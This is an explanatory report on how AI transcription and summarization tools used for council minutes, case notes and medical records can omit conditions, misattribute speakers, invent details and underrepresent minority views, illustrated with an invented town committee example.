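# How AI-drafted minutes, summaries and policies can distort institutional records over time

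## Institutional records and the AI tools that draft them

An institutional record is a document that an organization keeps as evidence of what people said, decided or did. Examples include a town council's minutes, a social worker's case notes and the policies a hospital adopts. Until recently, people wrote almost all of these documents. Many institutions now give part of this work to language models, AI systems that generate text. A model can condense an hour of recorded talk into a page, rewrite a report for new readers, or draft a policy from a one-line instruction.

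An AI draft can be fluent and mostly accurate and still differ from its source in small ways, such as omitting a condition or changing "may" to "will". One altered sentence often does no harm. But institutions build new documents out of old ones, and staff who weren't present act on what they find in the file. It therefore matters whether small changes cancel out or add up, and whether anyone would notice them. Most of the evidence on this comes from laboratory tests of language models, and much less comes from working institutions.

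### What makes a document a record

The usual definition of a record comes from ISO 15489, the international standard for records management. *Information and documentation — Records management* (ISO, 2016) defines a record as information that an organization or person creates, receives and maintains "as evidence and as an asset", either to meet legal obligations or in the course of business. A record can be in any format, so an email or an audio file can be one if the organization keeps it as proof that something happened.

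Under the standard, a record counts as authoritative evidence if it has authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. A record is authentic if someone can prove that it is what it purports to be and that the named author created it at the stated time. It is reliable if readers can trust it as "a full and accurate representation" of the events and can depend on it in later work. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record* explains that a record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered, with any authorized additions marked and traceable, and is usable if people can locate, retrieve and present it in good time.

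AI drafting threatens a record's reliability most. ISO recommends that records be created at the time of the event or soon afterwards, by people with direct knowledge of the facts or by systems routinely used for the business. A language model that summarizes a meeting has only the transcript, so the summary's reliability depends heavily on whoever checks it. Authenticity also becomes less clear if a clerk's name is on minutes that a model wrote and the clerk skimmed. Integrity guards against changes made after filing, so a summary that lost a condition before it was filed can remain in the archive, complete and unaltered, for decades.

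Several kinds of reader depend on records. ISO says the benefits of good recordkeeping include support in litigation, accountability and the protection of collective memory. British companies must keep board and committee minutes for at least ten years, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026). In the United States, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum that the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) sent to federal agencies in August 2026, says agencies' recordkeeping policies must help officials and their "successors in office" to act, allow Congress to scrutinize the agency, and protect the rights of people whom the government affects. The policies must also cover substantive decisions that officials reach orally, which meeting notes can record. Judges, auditors and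 new officials usually cannot check those notes against their own memory of the meeting.

### One meeting, several documents

An invented example illustrates the differences between documents. Eastmere's housing committee is discussing whether to move the town's night shelter from Mill Street to a former school on Park Road. The chair sums up by saying that the shelter can move if the fire inspection clears the building. Councillor Reid objects that the last bus to Park Road leaves at seven, so some people who work late may not be able to get there. The committee agrees to the move on the chair's condition and asks its officers to report the inspection result by 30 June.

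The recording is the audio or video of that discussion. A transcript is a word-for-word text of it, usually the output of speech recognition software. An AI summary is a language model's shortened version of the transcript. Approved minutes are the text that a clerk writes or edits and the committee then accepts as the official account. A policy differs from all of these, because it sets out what the institution will do from now on. Its drafters may still take their facts from old minutes. For Eastmere the documents might look like this:

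| Document | The decision | Reid's objection | The deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Move if the fire inspection clears the building | Last bus at seven; some late workers may not get there | 30 June |
| Transcript | Same words | Same words | "thirteenth of June" |
| AI summary | "The committee approved the move to Park Road." | "Members discussed transport." | 13 June |
| Approved minutes | Move, subject to a satisfactory fire inspection | Absent | 30 June |
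| Next year's policy | "The council provides overnight shelter at Park Road." | Absent | Absent |

The AI summary omits the condition and gives the wrong date, but it contains a slight hint of the objection. The clerk recorded the condition and the date correctly but left out Reid.

Lawyers warn clients about such mismatches. White & Case's *When every word is recorded* describes how one meeting may produce a recording, a transcript, an AI summary and formal minutes, each with different language, attribution and tone. In a dispute, the other side or a regulator may prefer whichever version has the most detail. Thomas and Pregasen (2026), in *AI Meeting Assistants*, add that each version may be open to disclosure in a lawsuit and may contradict other evidence. Both pieces are law firms' advice about risk, and neither names a case that was decided on such a mismatch.

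A meeting can have several written records before anyone summarizes it. On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI that lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) includes an unedited transcript, a "clean verbatim" transcript, captions and 45 official documents. The clean verbatim file is about 1.5 percent smaller than the unedited one. BetaNYC advises people to check the video before they quote from any of the material.

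In NARA's view, whether one of these texts is a record depends on what people do with it. An AI meeting summary is probably a federal record if staff circulate it or if it serves as the official account of the meeting. Notes that one employee keeps as a private reminder probably are not, though forwarding them by email could change that. The Australian records-management body RIMPA is firmer about recordings and transcripts. Its *Guideline for MS Team Meeting Recordings* (2026) advises against letting them replace formal minutes. Institutions also follow different rules on how long to keep drafts and transcripts.

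### From capture to reuse

Most AI-drafted meeting records begin with a notetaker. Bussewitz (2026), in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, defines it as an application or device that uses speech recognition and language models to record, transcribe and summarize conversations. The process varies, but the usual order is capture, transcription, summary, human approval, storage and reuse.

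One example is a tool that the UK's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is developing for housing officers at English councils, who often write up their visits in gaps between appointments. According to MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), an officer should be able to record a home visit on a phone, even without a signal. The software transcribes and summarizes the conversation and drafts case notes, which the officer then reviews and edits where necessary. MHCLG's design requires this review before any AI-generated text enters a case record.

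After approval, the note goes into storage. This can be a separate step, since the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* cautions that AI systems generally lack adequate records-management functions. A colleague then reads the note before the next visit, or pastes part of it into an assessment or a letter. Meeting assistants can also build searchable archives, as Thomas and Pregasen observe, so conversations that would once have gone unrecorded may turn up in a search years later.

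In the basic version of this sequence, each step works on the output of the previous one. If the transcript has "thirteenth" instead of "thirtieth", a model that summarizes the transcript cannot recover the right date from the audio. The officer or clerk who approves the draft was there and may remember the right date. Later readers have no memory of the event to check against, and often no recording.

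AI-drafted policies start with a prompt, perhaps with some older documents attached, rather than a meeting. The draft then goes through approval, storage and reuse much as minutes do. NARA lists five common uses of AI in federal agencies, four of which need no meeting: answering research questions, summarizing documents, preparing first drafts, transcribing or summarizing meetings, and revising existing text.

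### How widely institutions use these tools

Official surveys show that many people now use AI to write and summarize at work, though they rarely measure its use for records separately. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey that asked workers about 11 tasks. About 55 percent had used AI on the job for at least one of them, 32 percent to write communications, documentation or instructions, and 31 percent to interpret, translate or summarize information. That last figure was 46 percent among workers with at least a bachelor's degree and 16 percent among those with a high school diploma or less. *AI transcription and note taking technologies*, from the employment law firm Littler, cites a 2025 survey of 1,000 professionals in which one in five said they frequently used AI to draft notes during meetings.

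The Local Government Association surveyed English councils between December 2024 and February 2025 for its *State of the sector* (2025), and only a third replied. Of the respondents that were using or exploring AI, 84 percent had applied it to corporate functions, a category that includes meeting minutes but also procurement, finance and cyber security. Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, reviewed 101 published case studies and found that the most common uses were tasks such as note-taking, transcription and translation. Councils choose which projects to publicize, so the case studies are better evidence of what councils do with AI than of how many use it.

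Local Transcribe grew out of an earlier government tool, Minute, which more than 400 people in 22 councils tested. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* records trials in many settings, including committee meetings, safeguarding reviews and contract negotiations. MHCLG hopes to have about 1,000 users of Local Transcribe in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year.

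Councils mainly report time savings. Some users of Minute said it halved their note-taking, and many participants felt their output had improved. Fenning judges AI notes "typically 'good enough'" and easy for officers to review, but finds little robust quantitative evidence of what AI has done for councils. Hours saved are easy to count, but someone has to go back to the recordings to learn whether the notes were right. MHCLG plans continuous automated checks of transcription accuracy and summary quality.

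### What human minutes leave out

Human minute-takers do not produce a perfect record, so AI drafts should not be judged against one. Traditional minutes leave out the side comments, incomplete thoughts and informal remarks that White & Case expect to find in a machine transcript. The reasons are partly brevity and partly self-protection, which corporate lawyers openly acknowledge. In the ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say*, the lawyer Doug Raymond explains that minutes which reach a courtroom should be accurate and also have "the emphasis that the board would like". The Star's *All those AI notetakers* (2026) gives the example of an executive who boasts that an acquisition would help the company "dominate" its market. The remark could resurface in an antitrust case, and a discreet minute-taker would probably leave it out.

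These lawyers are thinking about company boards and their exposure in court. A public council owes residents some account of its reasons, so it has less excuse for emphasizing what flatters it. However, White & Case warn that directors who know of a verbatim record may speak less openly, so a full recording may capture a more guarded meeting.

This affects how testers should count failures. Suppose Eastmere's custom is to minute decisions but not debate. A tester who scores the AI summary against the full transcript will mark it down for reducing Reid's objection to "Members discussed transport", but one who scores it against the clerk's minutes will not, because the clerk left the objection out entirely. A fairer test would first settle what the committee's rules require, then give the same meetings to a competent clerk and a model and count each one's errors.

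A model's omission still differs from a clerk's. Someone can ask the clerk why Reid is missing, but a model may drop the objection without anyone having decided to. Clerks also write minutes differently from one another, while a single tool can repeat the same patterns across hundreds of meetings. Minute originally worked from a fixed set of templates, and the Local Government Association found some councils using the planning template for other long or complex meetings. If a template had a heading for actions but none for dissent, every record drafted from it would probably underreport dissent.

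### One-off errors and drift

A one-off error is a mistake that belongs to no pattern. The Star gives the example of a transcript that has "doesn't matter" where the speaker said "does matter". Eastmere's "thirteenth" is another. Such errors can be serious, particularly if the sentence comes up in court years later and nobody remembers what the speaker said. But the next one may well go the other way, so a thousand of them would make the archive unreliable without biasing it.

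Drift is change in one direction that builds up across successive versions of one document or across many records. Suppose Eastmere's summaries leave out the condition for most of the council's conditional decisions. Each omission looks like a small slip, but together the summaries give the impression that the council approves things outright, and an officer who joins five years later will learn that version of its history. How quickly this happens depends on how much each rewriting loses and how often anyone checks the source.

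The change can take several forms. An omission leaves out something the record should contain, such as the fire inspection. A framing shift alters tone or emphasis but keeps the basic facts, as when Reid's objection becomes "Members discussed transport". A certainty distortion changes how confidently a claim is stated, so that people who "may not be able to get there" become people who cannot. Any of these can happen once by accident or recur until it amounts to drift, and no one can tell which from a single record. Anyone can play back the Eastmere recording and find that the condition is missing from the summary, but finding out whether conditions usually go missing would require comparing many summaries with their recordings and counting how often a condition was dropped and how often one was added that nobody had stated.

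## What gets misheard, misattributed and left out

The two worst errors in Eastmere's AI summary arose at different stages. The speech recognition software transcribed the date incorrectly, and the language model left out the fire inspection. Researchers have measured errors at both stages, mostly using recordings collected for research. The main exception is medicine, where some doctors have checked AI-written notes of their own appointments.

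### Wrong words and wrong names

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate. Testers compare the software's text with a careful human transcript, count the words the software replaced, dropped or added, and divide by the number of words people said.

Automatic transcription of meetings can have high error rates. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested commercial transcription services on recordings of 129 English-language office meetings, each with three to seven people. The audio came from a single device at some distance from the speakers, as it would from a laptop on a conference table. ElevenLabs had a word error rate of 30.4 percent, Deepgram 31.7 percent, AssemblyAI 31.9 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe 39.3 percent. When the researchers added room noise, background chatter and sounds such as keyboards and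 doors, the rates ranged from 35.8 to 50.3 percent.

At a 30 percent error rate, a 6,500-word transcript would contain almost 2,000 errors. Many would be harmless, because the measure counts writing "a" instead of "the" as one error, just as it does writing "thirteenth" instead of "thirtieth". Vispute and colleagues point out that it can also penalize a transcript for putting simultaneous remarks in a different but equally valid order. This matters here because about 30 percent of the speech in these meetings overlaps.

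Crosstalk probably causes more transcription errors than distance from the microphone. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested systems on sentences from 100 people who each spoke alone. In a quiet room, a far microphone added less than 3 percentage points to the error rates of several systems, including ElevenLabs, and 8 to 10 points to those of the worst-affected systems. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because single sentences are easier to transcribe than conversation, but distance alone is unlikely to explain an error rate of 30 percent.

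The office meetings come from a collection made for NOTSOFAR-1, a 2024 competition in meeting transcription. According to *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*, a blog post that reviews this research, the winning system got about 22 percent of words wrong with one device and about 11 percent with several microphones. These error rates are not directly comparable with the higher 2026 ones, because competitors could tune their systems to this kind of recording and the scoring was different. Extra microphones probably still help, so a council that puts one phone in the middle of a large table is making accurate transcription much harder.

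A transcript also has to show who spoke. A stricter score counts even a correct word as an error if it appears under the wrong person's name. Using that score, Vispute and colleagues found an error rate of 33.6 percent for ElevenLabs and 55.1 percent for Deepgram, although the two were almost equal when only the words were scored. All three researchers list Foyer as their affiliation, and the test included that company's own product. But ElevenLabs did better than Foyer's product on this score, so the results do not obviously favor the company.

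Quick exchanges are a common cause of misattributed remarks. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a recorded research meeting. One person offered to explain something, a second said "Yeah", a third asked whether the code had good annotations, and the first person answered. Google's speech recognition joined all four turns into one block, and a separate speaker-recognition model then credited the whole block to the person who had only said "Yeah". At Eastmere, a similar error could credit Reid's objection to the chair.

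The problem grows when an institution searches its transcripts by speaker. The 129 office meetings involved 12 people. The best commercial combination of services in the test split them into 14 to 16 speakers, but another split them into 75. With the second system, a search for everything one councillor said over a year could miss much of it.

### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognition software sometimes produces words where there was no speech. A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, cited in the blog post, found that OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, invented text more often in recordings with more time without speech. Meetings have many such gaps, for example while someone looks for a slide. The study is now old, and its rates may not apply to current tools.

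A similar thing can happen later, when a language model writes a note from audio or a transcript with gaps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft medical notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. In one recording the patient's name was inaudible, and the note called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies. The note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a later doctor to withhold a drug the patient urgently needed.

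Courts may refuse to rely on an AI-generated transcript unless someone shows that it is reliable. In an April 2026 order, Jennifer Thurston, a federal judge in California, declined to consider the notetaker Otter's transcript of a call between lawyers. Her reason, quoted in *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*, was that "no party has made any effort to demonstrate its accuracy or trustworthiness".

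### Fitting a meeting into a page

A summary leaves out most of even a perfect transcript because it has to be short. Suppose the Eastmere committee talks for about 45 minutes, producing a 6,500-word transcript, and the council wants 400-word minutes. The minutes have room for one word in sixteen. Attendance, apologies and approval of the previous minutes take up 60 words. If eight agenda items share the rest equally, the night shelter gets 42 words.

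The table shows the five main claims from that item in plain sentences, with the number of words each needs.

| Claim | Words | Running total | What puts it at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee agreed to move the night shelter from Mill Street to the former school on Park Road. | 18 | 18 | Very little, since it is the outcome of the item |
| The move depends on the building passing its fire inspection. | 10 | 28 | The decision reads perfectly well without it |
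| Officers will report the inspection result by 30 June. | 9 | 37 | One misheard word changes the date |
| Councillor Reid objected that the last bus to Park Road leaves at seven. | 13 | 50 | It did not change the outcome, and it needs the right speaker label |
| Some people who work late may not be able to get there. | 12 | 62 | It makes little sense without the claim before it |

The decision, the condition and the deadline fit into 42 words, leaving no room for Reid's objection but enough for the three words "Members discussed transport". Vague phrases are so common in summaries partly because they acknowledge a subject in very few words. A wordy opening can also crowd out facts. If the minutes begin "The committee considered a report from officers on the future of the night shelter", those 14 words leave room for the decision and its condition but not for the deadline.

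Some length limit always applies, even though clerks and language models don't ration words this strictly and the council, which sets the limit, could allow the shelter item 62 words. The clerk or model therefore has to choose what to cut first. If a model consistently cuts objections before decisions, minority views will be left out most often.

### Types of summary error

*What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on meeting summaries and classifies the errors it describes. Five of these error types directly affect whether a record is accurate. The examples are from Eastmere.

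| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total omission | A relevant point is absent | The summary never mentions the fire inspection |
| Insufficient detail | The topic appears without its substance | "Members discussed transport." |
| Wrong reference | A statement or action goes to the wrong person | "The chair objected that the last bus leaves at seven." |
| Incorrect reasoning | The discussion does not support the conclusion | "Fewer people will use the shelter because the last bus leaves at seven." |
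| Invention | The summary adds or misstates something | "The council will run a late minibus." |

They also list repetition, incoherence, poor wording and events in the wrong order. Researchers usually call inventions hallucinations.

Testers can usually tell whether an AI draft invented something by checking the transcript. Omissions are harder to judge, because what counts as an omission depends on what the institution expects its minutes to contain.

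### How often meeting summaries go wrong

The best-known error counts are from 2024 and now have mainly historical value. For *What's under the hood*, four graduate students marked errors in 175 summaries that five models had written of 35 meetings. Three were older models specialized in summarizing, and the others were GPT-3.5 and Zephyr-7B, a small open model. *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* reports that 97 percent of one model's summaries lacked information. Omission stood out less clearly for GPT-3.5 and Zephyr. Kirstein and colleagues found that the most common faults in those two models' summaries were wrong references, repetition and poor wording.

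*What's Wrong?* (Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp, 2024), a second paper from the same year, covers 200 summaries. Of these, 81 percent had a total omission, 79 percent had a partial omission, 62 percent had invented content and 19 percent had a wrong reference. These shares come from the paper's reported accuracy for a detector that always answers "yes" when asked whether a summary contains a given error. Because the researchers deliberately included 31 summaries without errors and chose some of the models for their tendency to make severe mistakes, the figures don't estimate how often a normal tool fails.

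These older figures are also inflated because the summaries are so short. The transcripts in that dataset average about 9,000 words and the automatic summaries about 117, or roughly one summary word for every 78 in the transcript. Minutes of 400 words from a 6,500-word transcript are proportionally nearly five times as long, so they should leave out less.

Newer work gives lower rates for whole missing points, but on easier material. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues had annotators check 192 summaries that Meta's open model Llama 3.3 wrote of chats between people and an AI assistant. Of these, 29.7 percent failed to mention at least one turn of the conversation, and 73.4 percent left out at least one detail. About 70 percent contained at least one error from a broad group that included inventions, changed meanings and swapped speakers. The chats had 4 to 20 turns,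 while the meetings in the 2024 datasets averaged more than 500, so the low omission rate is weak evidence about summaries of council committee meetings.

The best comparison for more recent models uses documents rather than meetings. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Annotators who did not know which summaries were human-written ranked the human summary above the model's 66 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the model. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for information and faithfulness to the source, while GPT and Claude scored slightly higher than the human summaries for coherence. The human summaries were also shorter, so a tighter word limit does not explain the models' lower information scores.

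An AI-drafted summary that reads more smoothly than a clerk's may contain less of what the committee said. People who approve minutes can easily overlook this, because omissions are much harder to notice than clumsy sentences.

### Where in the meeting a point comes up

Whether a summary includes a point may also depend on where the point appears in the source, which researchers call a position effect. Ramnath and colleagues had annotators mark each turn that a summary had missed, and most of these turns came from the middle of the conversation. Invented remarks and explanations tended to appear at the end of the summary.

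In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) cut each source into three equal parts and used software to score how closely the summary resembled the beginning, middle and end. The software represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers counted a summary as biased toward the beginning if its similarity score for that part was more than 0.05 higher than its score for the middle.

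The test used 1,000 news interviews, 1,000 product reviews and four models that are now old. On average, the summaries were slightly more similar to the beginning of the source text than to its middle or end. For GPT-3.5's summaries of the interviews, the similarity scores were 0.840 for the beginning, 0.823 for the middle and 0.820 for the end. Between 4.0 and 7.6 percent of summaries exceeded the threshold for bias, depending on the model and the type of text.

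Some of this may be good summarizing, since news interviews often open with an introduction that states the subject, and a sensible summary would resemble it. Similarity scores also measure only how similar two passages are overall, not whether the summary kept a particular claim. A cleaner test would be to move the same remark to different points in a transcript and check whether the summary still included it.

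If the effect holds for meetings, it could particularly affect objections, which often come in the middle of an item because people need a proposal to object to. Reid, for example, spoke after the chair had summed up and before the committee agreed. An item's position on the agenda could matter too, in which case whoever arranges the agenda would unknowingly influence the record.

Alessa and colleagues had some success with summarizing each third of the source separately, giving each summary the same length and joining the results. This guarantees space for the middle, but it also gives a third of the minutes to the last third of the meeting, even if that discussion was trivial.

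### Omissions and inventions in medical notes

The closest thing to a measurement of AI-drafted records in normal use comes from medicine. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe in July and August 2024. They checked 356 of its draft notes, usually on the day of the visit. An omission was any information the physician would have included when writing the note without AI, so the drafts were compared with the physician's usual practice rather than the full conversation.

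By that standard, 18 percent of the drafts omitted something and 11.5 percent contained invented information. A further 9.3 percent included something from the conversation that was inaccurate or did not belong, such as a medication that the patient's spouse was taking. About two-thirds had no faults. The physicians were volunteers who judged their own notes from memory, without replaying the recordings, so they probably missed some errors.

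Inventions were rarer than omissions but more often dangerous. The physicians rated 9 of the 41 inventions and 7 of the 64 omissions as a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected, so the two kinds of error produced about the same number of serious risks. One draft falsely said that a patient had diabetes. Another left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

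Other studies also find omissions more common. In the largest sentence-by-sentence check, by Asgari and colleagues (2025), 50 doctors examined 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. According to Fox and colleagues, the check found that 1.47 percent of the note sentences contained an invention and 3.45 percent of the transcript sentences had been omitted. Because a transcript normally has many more sentences than the note, omissions would outnumber inventions by more than these percentages suggest. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44 percent of the inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Asgari and colleagues had ties to a vendor and tested experimental set-ups rather than a product in daily use.

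Summaries of existing files show the same pattern. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians made 147 comments on AI summaries of patients' charts and complained more often about missing information than about inventions. In one potentially serious invention, the summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the chart had "moderate".

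*One note in three* reports that omissions made up only 23 percent of errors, which seems to contradict earlier audits that put the share between 54 and 86 percent. For this study, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Most were recordings of real clinicians with actors or of other doctor–patient encounters, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3 percent had at least one error that survived a strict review by AI models. Two clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of 33 errors.

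The researchers attribute much of the disagreement between studies to how each one counts errors. They first instructed the reviewing model to reject an alleged error if there was any defensible reason to. They then gave the same model a sample of 115 notes and a more lenient instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 28 percent to more than 96 percent. Buyers can't usefully compare two vendors' error rates without knowing how each vendor counted.

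The review standard does not fully explain the low share of omissions, which stayed between 22 and 34 percent under every standard they tried. A likelier cause is the search that came before the review. Each of its eleven searches looked for one kind of error, and only one looked for omissions, so omissions were a minority of the candidates. Counting notes instead of errors removes most of the conflict, since Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4 percent of notes, close to the 18 percent at Davis. Omissions are therefore probably the more common fault, but nobody can yet give a reliable ratio. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models that score notes rarely detect omissions, so automatic checks are little help.

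Some of the errors followed a pattern, which matters more for institutional records than the overall error rate. One of the three scribes repeatedly left out diagnoses that the clinician had stated aloud. In one case it recorded the advice for gastroenteritis but never named the illness. These omissions occurred in 22 consultations, all with that product and across both of its note templates, so Fox and colleagues suspect the format of its notes. A clinic that used this product for years would accumulate records that list treatments without the diagnoses behind them.

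The other two products recorded physical examinations after telephone calls, presenting what the patient had described as if the doctor had observed it. Two products also recorded that a thumb splint was applied, although the clinician had immediately corrected the remark and chosen a wrist brace. The same thing could easily happen with committee minutes, because people in meetings often propose a date or a sum and then withdraw it.

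### How human notes compare

In the largest comparison of AI and human notes, a Veterans Health Administration study, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in all five cases, including for accuracy and thoroughness. Two recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both people wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The gap was widest in the noisy recording, where epocrates, a medical information service, gives average scores of 43.8 out of 50 for clinicians and 20.3 for AI.

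A smaller trial in an outpatient clinic had the opposite result. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair covering the same appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized but slightly less accurate.

The difference in working conditions may explain part of this. The clinicians in the Veterans study wrote from a recording, for a test. Those in the outpatient trial wrote notes as part of their usual work, when a busy doctor may put down only the essentials. A housing officer who writes up a visit between appointments works in conditions closer to those of the outpatient trial, and an AI draft may well contain more than the officer would have written.

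People also appear to add things that nobody said. A vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite found hallucinations in 31 percent of its AI notes and in 20 percent of the notes that physicians wrote for the same encounters. The test may be too strict, or the physicians may have included unspoken details that they could have known from earlier visits.

The rating scale is a weakness in both the Veterans study and the outpatient trial, which used versions of the same questionnaire. Raters score a note on qualities such as thoroughness. When two people rated each of 220 emergency department notes on this scale in 2017, before AI scribes, their scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Differences between raters could easily explain a gap of two or three points across 18 pairs of notes, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points, especially with 30 raters.

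## Whose views survive in a summary

A summary can rate well for accuracy and thoroughness and still leave out one person's view, because those ratings apply to the whole document. Suppose nine Eastmere councillors speak about the night shelter. Eight support the move for much the same reasons, and Reid warns about the last bus. A summary that gives only the shared reasons covers eight of the nine speakers. Adding Reid's objection and its consequence would use more than half of the item's word allowance to cover one more speaker.

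Leaving Reid out can therefore look sensible if the aim is to represent as many speakers as possible. Repetition probably favors the majority too, since the transcript contains the case for the move eight times and the warning about the bus once. Repetition is a fair guide to what a group thinks but a poor one to whether a warning is right, since Reid may be the only councillor who has ever taken that bus.

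Suppose that in January several night-shift cleaners can't get to Park Road. An inquiry couldn't tell from "Members discussed transport" whether the council knew of the risk. Officers reviewing the decision wouldn't learn that someone had foreseen the problem, or why the committee went ahead anyway.

Dissent can also have legal effect. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for many American states' company law, a director who attends a board meeting generally counts as agreeing to its decisions unless the minutes record a dissent or abstention, or the director gives written notice of one. If a board adopts as its minutes an AI summary that omits the dissent, that director may struggle to escape responsibility for a decision they opposed.

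### Minority opinions in public consultations

The most detailed evidence on minority views comes from summaries of written public comments, not meetings. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), Zhu, Yang and colleagues asked Americans ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance and how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people answered in their own words. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of the answers.

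Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six people rating each one. They first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including representativeness, or how well it reflected their own perspective. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. Its predictions of representativeness had a correlation of about 0.5 with the human ratings. This makes the predictions too unreliable for any one opinion, but more useful when averaged over hundreds of opinions.

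To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They defined the minority as participants who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the U.S. Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than they represented everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

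The scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to eight points on the original rating scale, because it also had to fit comparisons between pairs of summaries. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and 0.02 is less than 0.2. The tariff gap is modest, but it is about as large as the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models in the study.

People can be wrong about how common their views are, so the researchers also had software pick out opinions that were unusual in meaning. Across all ten questions, these scored 0.036 lower than the rest on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size scored only 0.001 lower, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The gap was similar for every model, between 0.031 and 0.040, which suggests that switching among them would not be enough to solve the problem.

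Some gap is probably unavoidable, because any short text about 1,000 opinions will resemble a common opinion more than a rare one. A lower score also doesn't mean the view is missing. A summary might give the majority three paragraphs and the minority one accurate sentence, which could be fair in a consultation report. One accurate sentence would be enough for Reid as well, but the study didn't count how often the summaries contained one.

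The evidence on the order of the comments is less consistent. According to the paper's abstract, models are sensitive to it, but a test in the appendix showed no clear effect. When GPT-5-mini and a version of Qwen3 summarized lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, the scores for comments at different positions varied without a trend. Summaries of conversations, however, missed more from the middle. The results probably differ because long lists of comments are repetitive, so most points from the middle also appear elsewhere. A lone objection appears only once, and an average over all comments can't show whether its position matters.

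### Human writers as a comparison

Zhu and colleagues had no human-written summaries for comparison, and human note-takers also decide whose views survive. The lawyers' advice on board minutes shows that some clients want note-takers to use that influence in their favor. A clerk whose job depends on the chair may have reason to soften a critic's words. A language model has no job to protect, and a transcript can record a trainee's remark as fully as the chief executive's if the microphone picks it up and the software labels the speaker correctly.

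AI could also help include the views of people who never attend meetings. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that town halls favor people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and tend to exclude shift workers, working parents and non-native speakers. Language models could translate written contributions and summarize thousands of them at little cost. They accept that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views, which Pei and Pentland helped measure in the tariff study. All three think designers should fix the problem rather than give up on the tools.

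The best experimental support for this optimism comes from the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, each member first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

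According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. However, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that support still tended to increase more for majority positions than for minority ones.

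These results are encouraging, but they come from the system's developers and apply to an unusual design. The developers' tests showed that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, and a basic notetaker that summarizes a transcript has no such step. The system also aims for common ground, and all nine Eastmere councillors could endorse a statement of common ground that didn't mention the bus. A clerk could more easily copy the round of criticism by sending the draft to everyone who spoke and asking what is missing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reviews several critics of the system and similarly concludes from them that approval isn't enough and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a text represents them.

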